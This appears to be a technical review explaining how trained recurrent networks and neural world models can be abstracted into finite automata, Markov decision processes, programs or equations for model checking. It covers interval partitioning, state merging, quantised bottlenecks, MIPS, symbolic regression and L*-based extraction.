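# Extracting finite-state and symbolic abstractions from trained neural dynamics models

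## What does it mean to turn a neural world model into a finite model?

A neural world model is a trained network that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. Robots and game-playing programs use such models to test a plan before acting on it. The network represents its situation as a vector of real numbers, and no program can check every value the vector might take, which makes it hard to prove things about the system. Extraction means building a smaller model from the network, with finitely many states or with rules short enough to read, so that a program can check every case. Researchers began extracting finite automata from small recurrent networks in the early 1990s, and much of the literature still concerns such networks.

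### The network

In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) write a world model in its simplest form as a function f that takes the current state s and an action a and returns a predicted next state and reward. For a warehouse robot, s might hold its position and speed, a might be "turn left", and f would predict where the robot will be a moment later. In most current systems, an encoder first compresses the observation, such as a camera image, into a short vector called the latent state, and the dynamics part of the network predicts the next latent state from it. In Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 system, which made the idea influential in deep learning, the encoder compressed a 64-by-64-pixel image into 32 numbers. Because the predicted state has the same form as the current state, the model can run on its own predictions for many steps. Small errors accumulate, and a policy (the rule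 that chooses the agent's actions) trained inside the model may learn to exploit them.

Here, "world model" always means the predicting network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, instead use the term for a simplified state of the world that a simple function can read off a network's activations, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's place on a floor plan. Their definition leaves out the effect of actions, and a network that simulates an environment need not contain a world model in their sense.

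Many world models also need memory, because one observation rarely shows everything that matters. A recurrent network stores this memory in a hidden state h, a vector it updates at each step by a fixed rule h' = F(h, x), where x is the new input. In a world model, x would contain the latest observation and the action. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, study a much smaller case, the parity task, in which the network reads zeros and ones one at a time and must output 1 whenever the number of ones so far is odd.

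### Automata

A finite automaton also reads symbols one at a time and moves between states, but it has finitely many states. It consists of an alphabet, a set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives the next state for each state and symbol. Two states, "even" and "odd", are enough to track the parity of the number of 1s, since a 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, point out that a recurrent classifier already fits this description, except that its set of states may be infinite.

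During training, a network with infinitely many possible states sometimes comes to behave as a finite machine. van Rossem and Saxe trained a recurrent layer of 100 units on every parity string up to length ten. Late in training, the hidden vectors for different strings merged until finitely many remained. At that point the network began to answer correctly at all lengths, and its error fell to zero in tests on strings of up to 10,000 symbols. Casey proved in 1996 that a recurrent network which robustly learns a regular language (one that some finite automaton recognises) must organise its state space to match the automaton, a result recounted in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026). Parity is a favourable case because a finite machine can represent it exactly, which is not true of a warehouse.

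### Finite decision processes and model checking

A finite Markov decision process, or finite MDP, adds probabilities to this sort of automaton. It has finitely many states and actions, and for each state and action it gives the probability of every next state. Suppose the robot's world has three states, "corridor", "dock" and "collision". From the corridor, driving fast leads to the dock with probability 0.9 and to a collision with probability 0.02. Driving slowly leads to the dock with probability 0.5 and to a collision with probability 0.001. Otherwise, the robot stays in the corridor. A run ends at the dock or in a collision.

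Model checking means computing, over all behaviours of such a model, whether a stated property holds, or how probable it is. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, the property "never reach a collision" is written G ¬collision, where G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not". This property fails in this MDP if it must hold for every behaviour, because either action can lead to a crash. The probabilistic version, P≥0.99 [G ¬collision], requires at least a 99 per cent chance of never colliding. Let p be the probability that the robot eventually collides. If it always drives fast, p = 0.02 + 0.08p, which gives about 2.2 per cent, so this policy fails the requirement. If it always drives slowly, p = 0.001 + 0.499p, which gives about 0.2 per cent, so this policy meets it.

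For larger models, the checker does the same calculation with one unknown for each state. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) lists PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset as the mature general-purpose model checkers. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build an MDP in Python, check it and extract a policy.

All this depends on the number of states being finite. For a Büchi automaton, a finite automaton that reads infinite strings, an algorithm can decide whether the automaton accepts any string in time proportional to its number of states and transitions. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proves that no algorithm can answer the corresponding question for every recurrent network, even for simple networks that read a finite alphabet. The proof uses the known result that no algorithm can decide, for every probabilistic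 automaton, whether some string reaches acceptance with at least a given probability. A probabilistic automaton is a finite machine that moves between states at random with fixed probabilities. A recurrent network can store the automaton's probability of being in each state in its hidden vector and update these probabilities exactly, so an algorithm that answered the question for every network would also answer it for every probabilistic automaton.

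Every network run on a computer is already finite, because the computer stores each number in finitely many bits, but it can have far too many states for this to help. A latent state made of thirty-two 32-bit numbers has 2^1024 possible combinations, a number with 309 digits. Cutting each dimension into just ten intervals still leaves 10^32 boxes, and every further dimension multiplies the count by ten. Researchers call this growth state explosion.

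### What an extraction has to supply

Turning a neural world model into a finite model starts with a map φ that assigns each hidden or latent vector to one of finitely many abstract states, so each abstract state stands for a region of vectors. The finite model also needs transitions between abstract states. Finally, it needs labels, which are named facts such as "collision" that are true or false in each state. A checker needs these labels to evaluate G ¬collision, because they specify which states count as collisions.

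Ideally the map and the transitions satisfy

φ(F(h, x)) = δ(φ(h), x)

for every hidden state h that the network can reach and every input x. In words, letting the network take a step and then looking up the abstract state gives the same answer as looking up the abstract state first and then following the automaton's arrow. If the condition holds, and the automaton starts in the right state, it keeps pace with the network for any number of steps, by induction.

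*Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction of Markov Decision Processes* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) requires each real state to have the same labels as the abstract state that φ maps it to. If a region contains both crashes and near misses, no label is correct for all its states, even if its transitions are accurate.

The map should also be reasonably simple. Li and colleagues note that, under their own definition, if the function that reads the activations can be arbitrarily complicated, its existence shows little about the network. Extraction carries the same risk. If a second, equally opaque network connects three states to the original network, the result may still be useful to a model checker, but a person who reads the three states will not understand much about the original network.

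In practice, the equation usually fails somewhere, meaning that two vectors in the same region receive the same input but land in different regions. How the builder handles these cases largely determines what anyone can claim about the finite model.

### Agreement, measured error and coverage

The easiest choice is to keep one arrow and drop the rest. The method in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* clusters hidden vectors and starts from the most common transition for each cluster and symbol. The builder can then run the network and the automaton on the same test strings and count how often they agree. Even a high rate of agreement is evidence only about the tested strings and, with some statistical care, others drawn in the same way. Weiss and colleagues search for disagreements, which is a harder test than random sampling, but they warn that finding none does not guarantee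 that the automaton and the network are equivalent.

A builder can instead keep the arrows with their probabilities and measure how wrong they are. Delgrange and colleagues do this with what they call local losses. For transitions the loss is

L = E[ d( φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a) ) ]

Here P(· | s, a) is the true distribution over next states, φP is that distribution after the map has sorted it into abstract states, P̄ is the abstract model's prediction, and d is a distance between distributions. The average E is over the states and actions visited under a given policy. A small loss gives a bound on how far the original and abstract models are from bisimulation, a strict sense in which two states behave alike. This is approximate equivalence with a measured error, which is a much stronger result than a test score. But because the loss is an average, it can hide large errors in rarely visited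 places, which is where collisions tend to happen. If the robot passes a certain junction once in ten thousand steps, and distances cannot exceed 1, the junction adds at most 0.0001 to the loss even when the abstract model gets it completely wrong.

The cautious choice is to keep every transition the original system might make. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, build a finite transition system in a compressed space and prove that it contains all the behaviours of the original. If every path from an abstract state reaches the goal and avoids the unsafe states, so does every real trajectory that starts in the corresponding region. This is sound coverage, the only one of the three claims that rules out a collision altogether. However, the extra transitions create paths that the original system can never follow,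 so the checker may report a collision that could not happen. The proof also assumes a degree of smoothness in the unknown dynamics that data alone cannot confirm. Where probabilities matter, interval MDPs serve a similar purpose by giving each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value.

A finite model can also leave out some of the network's behaviours instead of adding extra ones. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, extract a Markov chain (an MDP without choices) from a small transformer that plans manufacturing steps. At each step they keep the continuations to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.5 per cent and send the remaining probability to a dead end. Every path they keep is a real path of the network with its true probability, so if the checker finds an illegal ordering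 of steps, the network can produce it. If the checker finds none, the network may still produce one along a discarded path. For example, if 2 per cent of the probability went to the dead end, the chance of an illegal plan could be anything from zero to 2 per cent. A model that includes all the network's behaviours, and possibly some extra ones, is better suited to ruling out violations.

### From abstraction to network, from network to world

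A proof about a finite model applies only to that model. Extending the result to an actual warehouse usually requires evidence that the finite model matches the neural model, and a different kind of evidence that the neural model matches the warehouse.

The difference between the abstraction and the network can in principle be bounded mathematically, since the builder has the network's weights and can query it at will. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the standard method, which is to bound the distance between the two models and tighten the requirement by that amount. If the abstraction's collision probability can be off by 0.3 percentage points and the limit is 1 per cent, the checker should use a limit of 0.7 per cent.

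Analyzing a network's weights cannot establish that the network models its environment correctly. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond Static Environments* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a main corridor and finds a shortcut it has rarely visited. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but it is used by forklifts, which never appeared in the data. A perfect abstraction of this world model would reproduce the mistake, and a model checker would certify the route as safe.

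Some methods avoid the intermediate step. Delgrange and colleagues compare their abstract model with transitions sampled from the environment, and Reed and colleagues also work from samples of the real system. This has the advantage of leaving only one gap, between the abstract model and the real system. But applying the abstract model's results to the real system then depends entirely on what the samples contain and on the assumptions used to generalize from them.

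### Classifiers, policies and world models

What an extracted model describes depends on the kind of network it came from. A sequence classifier, such as the parity network, accepts or rejects strings, so an automaton extracted from it describes which strings the network accepts and does not model an environment. A policy maps observations to actions. One can extract rules from it ("if the path ahead is blocked, brake"), but a collision is an event in the warehouse, so checking G ¬collision also requires a model of how the warehouse responds. A world model provides this, but it does not choose actions, so the checker must either be given a policy or check every possible choice of actions.

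In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) produce a small explicit MDP together with a simplified copy of the original policy that runs on it. Their guarantees apply to the copy, not to the original policy.

### A one-neuron example

A network with a single hidden number is enough to show most of these issues:

h' = tanh(2h + x)

The function tanh maps any real number into the range between −1 and 1 and keeps its sign. Here x can be seen as an action and h as the latent state of a very small world model, or the whole system as a one-neuron memory. If h starts at 0.5 and there is no input (x = 0), its next two values are about 0.76 and 0.91. Starting at −0.5 gives the same values with negative signs. The neuron seems to store the sign of h until a large enough input of the opposite sign flips it.

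A natural candidate for the finite model is a machine with two states, "negative" and "positive". The map φ takes the sign of h, with zero assigned to one of the two states. The transition function δ keeps the current state when there is no input and switches it when a strong input of the opposite sign arrives. This machine is correct only if φ(F(h, x)) = δ(φ(h), x) for every h between −1 and 1 and every input x that the neuron may receive, including weak ones.

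## How can a network's internal states be turned into an automaton or a program?

### Dividing up the hidden space

The most direct way to build the map φ is to divide the range of each hidden unit's value into equal intervals. With N hidden units and q intervals for each, this splits the hidden space into q^N boxes, and each box is a candidate state. Lee Giles and colleagues extracted automata from recurrent string classifiers by grouping hidden vectors in the early 1990s, and Christian Omlin and Giles described the equal-interval method in detail in 1996.

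The procedure then explores the boxes breadth-first, following all one-symbol strings, then all two-symbol strings, and so on. It starts from the network's initial hidden vector, feeds in each possible symbol, and records which box the new vector lands in. An unvisited box becomes a new state, and the search continues from that vector. If the search has already visited the box, it draws an arrow to the existing state and stops following that path. When no paths remain, a minimisation algorithm merges states that give the same result for every further input. Omlin and Giles begin with a small q and raise it until the automaton classifies the training strings correctly.

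The one-neuron network h' = tanh(2h + x) shows how this can go wrong. Suppose it starts at h = 0, reads only the inputs +1 and −1, and accepts a string if h ends up positive. Cutting the range at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 gives four intervals, A, B, C and D from left to right, with 0 in C. From 0, the input +1 gives 0.76, in D, and −1 gives −0.76, in A. From 0.76, the input −1 gives 0.48, in C. The search has already visited C, so it draws an arrow from D to C and doesn't explore from 0.48. But 0 and 0.48 behave differently. After another −1, the network moves from 0.48 to −0.04, in B, while the automaton moves from C to A, because its arrow was computed from 0. If the next input is +1, the network ends at 0.73 and accepts, but the automaton ends in B and rejects.

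Narrower intervals would separate 0 from 0.48 but could cause state explosion. The search creates only the boxes it reaches, which may be few, but the method does not guarantee that the number stays small.

Clustering places the regions where the hidden vectors are. The k-means algorithm assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres until the groups settle. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) used k-means with 20 clusters as a baseline. A majority vote among the vectors in each cluster decides whether the cluster accepts and which cluster follows it after each symbol. The paper tested this on the Tomita languages, seven simple sets of strings over two letters that have been the standard benchmark since 1982. The baseline found the correct automaton for six of them. On the seventh, which allows at most four alternating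 blocks of letters (some b's, some a's, some b's, some a's), it produced a one-state machine that agreed with the network on only 57 per cent of test strings. When vectors in a cluster disagree, voting discards the minority, even when the minority matters.

### Merging similar states

Merrill and Tsilivis's own method works in the opposite direction. It begins with an automaton that has far too many states and combines them.

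One extraction method starts by running the network on a sample of strings and building a prefix tree, which has one state for each distinct prefix of those strings. The string "ab" contributes three states, for the empty string, "a" and "ab", and each state records whether the network accepts that prefix. The tree reproduces the network's decisions on the sample but rejects every string that is not in the tree.

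Next, they merge two states if both accept or both reject and their hidden vectors have a cosine similarity above 1 − κ, where κ is a small tolerance, usually 0.01. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The merged state keeps the arrows of both. For a network that accepts the strings made by repeating "ab", the states for the empty string and for "ab" should merge, which turns the path from one to the other into a loop. The automaton can then accept "ababab" even if the sample never contained it. Finally, minimisation removes any redundant states that remain. It doesn't change which strings the automaton accepts, so any mistakes about new strings come from the merging, which preserves the network's decisions only on the sample.

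The extracted machine depends heavily on the tolerance. For the "ab" language, a tolerance of κ = 0.5 merged too many states and left a machine that accepts only the empty string. A strict tolerance left many extra states, but minimisation then reduced the machine to the correct two.

Merrill and Tsilivis justify a small κ with a short proof about saturated networks, meaning those whose hidden numbers have all moved close to −1 or +1. Scale each vector to length 1. If two saturated vectors in d dimensions differ at all, they differ in at least one coordinate, so they are at least 2/√d apart. Suppose each real vector lies within ε of its saturated version. Two vectors with cosine similarity of at least 1 − κ are at most √(2κ) apart, so they must share a saturated version whenever

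√(2κ) + 2ε < 2/√d.

With 100 hidden numbers and κ = 0.01, this holds if ε is below about 0.03. The value of κ was chosen without checking how saturated the networks were, so the proof explains why the method should work but does not guarantee any particular result.

In their tests, each network had a hidden state of 100 numbers and classified its language perfectly. Using 300 strings, the method recovered the correct automaton for each of the first six Tomita languages in all five runs. For the seventh, it found the exact automaton in three of five runs and agreed with the network on 99.6 per cent of test strings on average. The method uses a fixed sample, whereas the query-learning methods that Weiss and colleagues use must keep querying the network. However, the largest of these automata has only four states, and the alphabet has two letters. Merrill and Tsilivis leave larger state spaces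 and alphabets to future work.

The length of training also affected the result. On the sixth language, a network had perfect accuracy after both 2 and 20 epochs (passes through the training data), but after 20 it yielded a correct automaton from much less data. On the first six languages, the number of states left after merging tended to fall as training continued. The network's hidden vectors were becoming more like the states of a finite machine even though its test score had stopped changing.

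### Why trained networks form finite states

Casey's 1996 theorem shows that a network that robustly learns a regular language must organise its hidden states to match the language's automaton. The theorem describes networks that have already learned the language, and doesn't explain how training produces this organisation.

van Rossem and Saxe followed the process in their parity network. They extracted an automaton at every epoch, counting two hidden vectors as one state if they lay within a small distance of each other. At first, the automaton grew into a full tree, much like a prefix tree, with separate states for different strings. The merging began around the time the training error reached zero.

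Their explanation starts from the smooth change in a network's output as its hidden vector changes. If two strings should give the same output and the network already gets one right, moving the other string's vector towards the first string's vector improves the other string's output. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error, can therefore pull the two vectors together even though the training objective does not reward simplicity.

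They turned this into an equation for two nearby vectors. In a simplified model of training, the final distance d between them satisfies

d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²).

B² is proportional to the average squared difference between the correct outputs for the two strings, over all continuations in the training data. A equals d₀² − cNp₀²/d₀², where d₀ is the initial distance, p₀² is the initial average squared difference between the network's two predictions, N is the number of continuations, and c compares how fast the hidden vectors and the output map learn. The distance reaches zero only if B = 0 and A is negative. B = 0 means that the two strings have the same correct output after every continuation, which is exactly when an automaton can treat them as one state. In the parity experiment, 103,460 pairs of vectors merged, and every pair met this condition.

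The condition on A requires enough training data and small enough initial weights. With too little data or initial weights that were too large, the network fitted its training strings with a tree and did no better than chance on strings of length 100. Past a sharp boundary, it got all of them right. The theory also predicts that short strings merge less easily than long ones, and the trained network kept many more states than the two it needed. Minimisation reduced them to two, so even a perfectly learned finite machine may need minimising before anyone can read it.

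Van Rossem and Saxe saw similar behaviour on tasks defined by randomly generated automata. But in a transformer trained on modular subtraction, they found no clear merging of hidden states, only of attention patterns (the weights a transformer uses to combine positions in its input). Methods that group hidden vectors may therefore not work for world models built on transformers.

The equation also suggests why a world model of a warehouse might never collapse into finitely many states. Two robot positions a centimetre apart require slightly different predictions, so B is small but not zero, and their vectors should stay slightly apart. Extracting a finite set of states would mean choosing which of these differences to ignore.

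### Forcing a network to use discrete states

One can also change the network so that its memory becomes discrete, as Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) did in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. They ran a trained policy, recorded its hidden vectors and its encoded observations, and trained an autoencoder on each set. An autoencoder compresses its input into a code and reconstructs the input from that code. Each unit of their codes could take only the values −1, 0 and 1. They then inserted the autoencoders into the policy, so that every hidden vector passed through its code before the next step. Where performance dropped, they retrained the whole network to match the original policy's action probabilities.

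This insertion, called a quantised bottleneck, removes the problem shown by the one-neuron example. Two hidden vectors with the same code produce the same reconstruction, so the network processes them identically from then on, and φ(F(h, x)) = δ(φ(h), x) holds by construction. This guarantee applies only to the modified network, and how closely that network resembles the original must be measured.

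To extract the machine, Koul and colleagues ran the modified policy, listed the codes that occurred and the transitions between them, and minimised the result. On the Tomita languages, a 16-unit code gave the known minimal machine for every language except the sixth. They also tried six Atari games, with hidden-state codes of 64 or 128 units. The ranges below cover their four settings for each game.

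| Game | Original policy's score | Extracted machine's score | States before minimisation | States after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

The Freeway machine always moves up, and the Bowling machine ignores the screen and plays a fixed sequence of actions. The losses in Breakout and Space Invaders are more worrying for safety. Koul and colleagues traced them to rare situations that the autoencoders reconstructed badly. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board, but the extracted machine never did and the game timed out. Collisions are also rare, so an autoencoder could reconstruct them badly too.

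Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, re-examined these machines and concluded that minimisation had made them harder to understand. Minimisation merges states based only on their actions and transitions, so each state of the Pong machine stood for frames that look completely different to a person. Minimisation can likewise merge states with different safety labels, such as a crash and a near miss, if the machine outputs only actions and the policy responds to both in the same way.

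They started instead from the unminimised machine and simplified it in ways that kept its decision points, the states where the next step depends on the observation. Then they removed branches one at a time and checked whether the score fell. In all seven Atari games they tried, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score, leaving a fixed sequence of actions. In one Pong machine, the policy chose between three loops according to a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, but the choice did not affect the score. Because these games were deterministic, a fixed sequence could always work, so a high score did not show that the policy was reacting to the ball.

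The method did worse when the environment varied. For Lunar Lander, a landing task with random starting conditions, 184 and 230 decision points remained after pruning at the two code sizes. The minimised machines also scored lower than the machines they came from (165 against 180 and 147 against 205), probably because the transition table contains only transitions that occurred in the recorded runs, and the minimiser can fill the gaps in any way that reduces the number of states. In Atari games with added randomness, different episodes passed through largely separate sets of states. Danesh and colleagues could not tell whether their method had failed or the policies had memorised many separate trajectories.

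An extracted policy can be checked once there is also a finite model of the environment. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) adapts the quantised bottleneck for this purpose. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the agent sees only observations, not the state itself. A code of three units gives at most 27 memory states, and combining these with a finite POMDP produces a finite Markov chain that a model checker can analyse. The environment model is given in advance here, but with a neural world model it would also have to be extracted.

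*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* prepares the hidden states during training instead. A transducer is an automaton that also writes output as it reads, for example turning "run" plus a third-person tag into "runs". The method trains a simple recurrent network to predict each piece of output, with a penalty that limits how much one update can stretch the distance between two hidden vectors. Vectors that start close therefore tend to stay close, as the map φ needs. The method then clusters the vectors with k-means. If the same symbol leads from one cluster to two different clusters often enough, it fits a classifier to split the first cluster in two.

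The extracted transducers beat the classical learning algorithms on 21 of 22 datasets of word inflection in different languages. Their accuracy ranged from 38 to 99 per cent, and on two languages they matched hand-written transducers. They did much worse at predicting pronunciation from spelling, with accuracies of 6 to 60 per cent. One reason is that a network reading from left to right has not yet seen the letters that determine, for example, whether a "c" sounds as it does in "cat" or in "cent". The extracted transducers can also be much larger than hand-written ones. For Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, the extracted transducer had 280 states, while the hand-written one had 30 and was equally accurate. These scores compare the transducers with the correct answers and not with the networks, so they do not measure how faithful the extraction was.

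### From hidden states to programs

We can list 280 states without knowing what they mean. If the states represent numbers, a short program can replace the list. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that searches for such programs automatically.

MIPS first searches for the smallest recurrent network that performs a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights. One can rotate or stretch the hidden space and adjust the other weights to compensate without changing the function the network computes. MIPS therefore picks a version in which the hidden numbers interact as little as possible, and rounds weights that are within 0.01 of an integer. For a network trained to add up the last five inputs, this simplification replaced a program full of constants such as 483 and −187 with one that stores the last five numbers and adds them.

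Next, MIPS checks how the hidden vectors are arranged. If they form a regular grid, it assigns each vector a tuple of integers. For example, the one-dimensional vectors 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 have gaps that are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS rewrites them as 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.2. If the vectors instead form 2^b clusters, MIPS treats each cluster as a string of b bits and tries every assignment of strings to clusters. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. Finally, it searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the network's updates on these integers or bits.

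For binary addition, the hidden vectors formed four clusters, which MIPS represented as an output bit and a carry bit. The resulting program uses the method taught in school, adding the two digits and the carry, writing down the last digit and carrying the rest. Michaud and colleagues then wrote a proof by hand in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, that the program adds binary numbers of any length correctly. The proof covers only the program, and the claim that the network computes the same thing is still based on finite tests.

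MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time of the comparison in January 2024, solved 30 from examples alone, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The 62 tasks include only those that the networks had learned perfectly. MIPS succeeded on three of four tasks that simulate simple Newtonian motion (a free body, gravity and a spring, but not a magnetic field), which are the closest in the set to a world model. It failed on all five tasks that add numbers in bases 3 to 7. Sometimes noise put a few wrong integers into the table, and the search could not find an exact formula. In the tasks that ask for the most frequent number, the networks stored information in continuous values, so there was no grid to find.

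More recent work moves from recurrent networks to transformers. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts readable programs from the Discrete Transformer, an architecture designed for this purpose. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), a language model writes Python programs that imitate attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a transformer. Some of these programs can replace the heads they describe.

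### From dynamics models to equations

Continuous values are not an obstacle if the goal is an equation instead of an automaton. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) extracts equations from networks that predict how particles move. These networks are world models without actions, so they are closer to this report's subject than the classifiers above.

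The model is a graph network, whose structure resembles Newtonian mechanics. One learned function takes each pair of particles and computes a vector, called a message. The network adds up the messages that each particle receives, and a second learned function turns the sum into an acceleration. Nothing in training requires the messages to be forces. The training data were simulations of four or eight particles interacting through springs, gravity-like attraction, electric charge or other forces.

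Whether the messages resembled forces depended on how many numbers each message could use. With 100 unrestricted numbers per message, the messages bore almost no relation to the true forces. With one number per spatial dimension, a linear combination of the true force components explained at least 94 per cent of the variation in the messages for every system listed. A penalty that pushes unneeded message numbers towards zero worked almost perfectly for springs and gravity-like forces but failed for charged particles.

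The next step is symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of data. The authors used a program that combines and mutates formulas and keeps the simple and accurate ones, and they applied it to each learned function separately. This makes the search far smaller. If each of two functions has a billion candidate formulas, fitting both at once means considering 10^18 combinations, while fitting them one at a time means considering two billion. For particles joined by springs in two dimensions, the search returned a message that, after rounding and dropping a small constant, is

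(0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r),

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical separations of the two particles and r is the distance between them. This is the force of a spring with natural length 1, measured along one particular direction. The method also recovered an inverse-square law and a force that switches off at short distances, although the authors note that it does not always succeed. A variant that learns energy instead of force found the correct potential for charged particles.

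Such an equation still describes infinitely many states, so a model checker cannot enumerate them. But if the equation matches the network, other verification tools can analyze its few terms instead of thousands of weights.

A formula extracted from a network may not behave like the network, as an experiment on static data shows. Cranmer and colleagues trained a graph network to predict how dense the universe is around clumps of dark matter, leaving out the densest 20 per cent of cases, and extracted a formula from it. The network's average error was smaller than the formula's on the training cases (0.063 against 0.081) but larger on the cases left out (0.142 against 0.089). A scientist looking for a law would prefer the formula, but someone trying to verify the network could not rely on it, because the two disagree, most of all where the network has seen no data. Proving a safety property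 for the formula would be a reason to use the formula in place of the network, but it would not show that the network is safe.

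## Can an automaton be learned by questioning the network?

A program can feed the network chosen strings and infer an equivalent automaton from the network's outputs, instead of grouping hidden vectors. Most work of this kind builds on L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987.

### How L* learns an automaton

L* learns from a teacher, which can be any person or program that answers two kinds of query. In a membership query, L* gives the teacher a string, and the teacher answers whether the language contains it. In an equivalence query, L* proposes a complete automaton, and the teacher either confirms that it is right or returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

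L* keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a prefix (a string read so far), each column for a suffix that might follow it, and each cell records whether the language contains the prefix followed by the suffix. Two prefixes with different rows must lead to different states, because for at least one suffix, only one of the two resulting strings is in the language. L* assumes that prefixes with identical rows lead to the same state until it finds evidence against this.

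Before L* proposes a candidate, the table must be closed and consistent. The table is closed if adding one symbol to any state's prefix gives a row that already belongs to some state, so every transition has a destination. It is consistent if any two prefixes with the same row still have matching rows after the same symbol is added to both, so no transition has two destinations.

Suppose the language consists of the strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. L* starts with the empty string as its only state and its only column. It queries the empty string, 0 and 1, and learns that the language contains the first two but not the third. The row for 1 matches no known state, so the table is not closed, and L* makes 1 a second state. It then queries 10 and 11.

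| Prefix | In the language? | What L* concludes |
|---|---|---|
| empty string | yes | first state ("even") |
| 1 | no | second state ("odd") |
| 0 | yes | from "even", 0 leads to "even" |
| 10 | no | from "odd", 0 leads to "odd" |
| 11 | yes | from "odd", 1 leads to "even" |

The table is now closed and consistent, and the teacher confirms the two-state machine. Learning it took five membership queries and one equivalence query.

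Counterexamples matter when the table closes before it distinguishes all the states. If the language contains the strings whose number of 1s is divisible by three, then 1, 10 and 11 all get the answer "no", and L* builds a two-state machine that accepts only strings without 1s. The teacher returns the counterexample 111, and L* adds it and its prefixes as rows. The rows for 1 and 11 are the same, but appending a 1 to each gives 11, which is not in the language, and 111, which is. The table is inconsistent, so L* adds the suffix 1 as a column, which separates the two prefixes and produces the correct three-state machine.

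*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) states that if the teacher answers every query according to some regular language, L* finds the unique smallest automaton for that language after polynomially many steps.

### A trained network as the teacher

Weiss and colleagues use a trained recurrent network as the teacher. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the string. Equivalence queries are harder. A program that could always answer them could decide whether a network accepts at least one string, by comparing the network with the automaton that rejects everything. Bollig's proof rules out a general algorithm for questions of that kind, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer.

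They do this with a second finite description of the network, a partition of its hidden space that they explore breadth-first, as Omlin and Giles did. If L*'s hypothesis and the partition both match the network, the two must also match each other, so any string on which they disagree is worth running through the network.

At the start, the partition has a single region that contains every hidden vector. The program walks through the hypothesis and the partition in parallel, one symbol at a time, and notes which hypothesis state goes with which region. L* always proposes a minimal automaton, so no two of its states behave alike, and each region should match only one of them. The walk can run into two kinds of conflict:

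- In a classification conflict, the network accepts a string that the hypothesis rejects, or the reverse. That string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to improve the hypothesis.
- In a clustering conflict, two strings w₁ and w₂ lead to the same region but to different hypothesis states. Some suffix s must separate those two states, so the program runs w₁s and w₂s through the network. If the network disagrees with the hypothesis on either one, the program has found a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the network itself treats w₁ and w₂ differently, so the region is too coarse and the program splits it.

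In the parity example, the empty string and the string 1 are both in the single region at first, but the hypothesis puts them in the states "even" and "odd". The network accepts one and rejects the other, just as the hypothesis does, so the program splits the region and restarts the walk.

The program makes the split by fitting a support-vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with the widest possible margin. Here, the two groups are the new hidden vector and the vectors that reached the region earlier. Each split adds exactly one region, regardless of how many numbers the hidden state contains. The program refines the partition only after a concrete string has shown that it is too coarse. This general method is called counterexample-guided refinement. The interval method failed on the one-neuron example because it has no such check.

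The partition starts out so coarse that it may agree with a tiny, wrong hypothesis. To guard against this, Weiss and colleagues start with one accepted and one rejected string and make the first split much finer than the rest. This split divides the region along the ten dimensions where the conflicting vectors differ most, creating up to 1,024 (2^10) regions. For some networks, the partition and the hypothesis still don't agree when the time limit expires, and the program returns its latest hypothesis.

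### What the method found

Weiss and colleagues tested their method on GRUs and LSTMs, the two most common kinds of recurrent network with learned memory. For the seven Tomita languages, the method extracted the correct automaton from every network in under two seconds. They then generated random languages over a three-letter alphabet whose smallest automata had ten states, and trained GRUs with hidden sizes of 50, 100 and 500 on them. With extraction limited to 30 seconds, most of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states (one had 155). The automata agreed with their networks on at least 99.8 per cent of random test strings, even at a length of 1,000 symbols.

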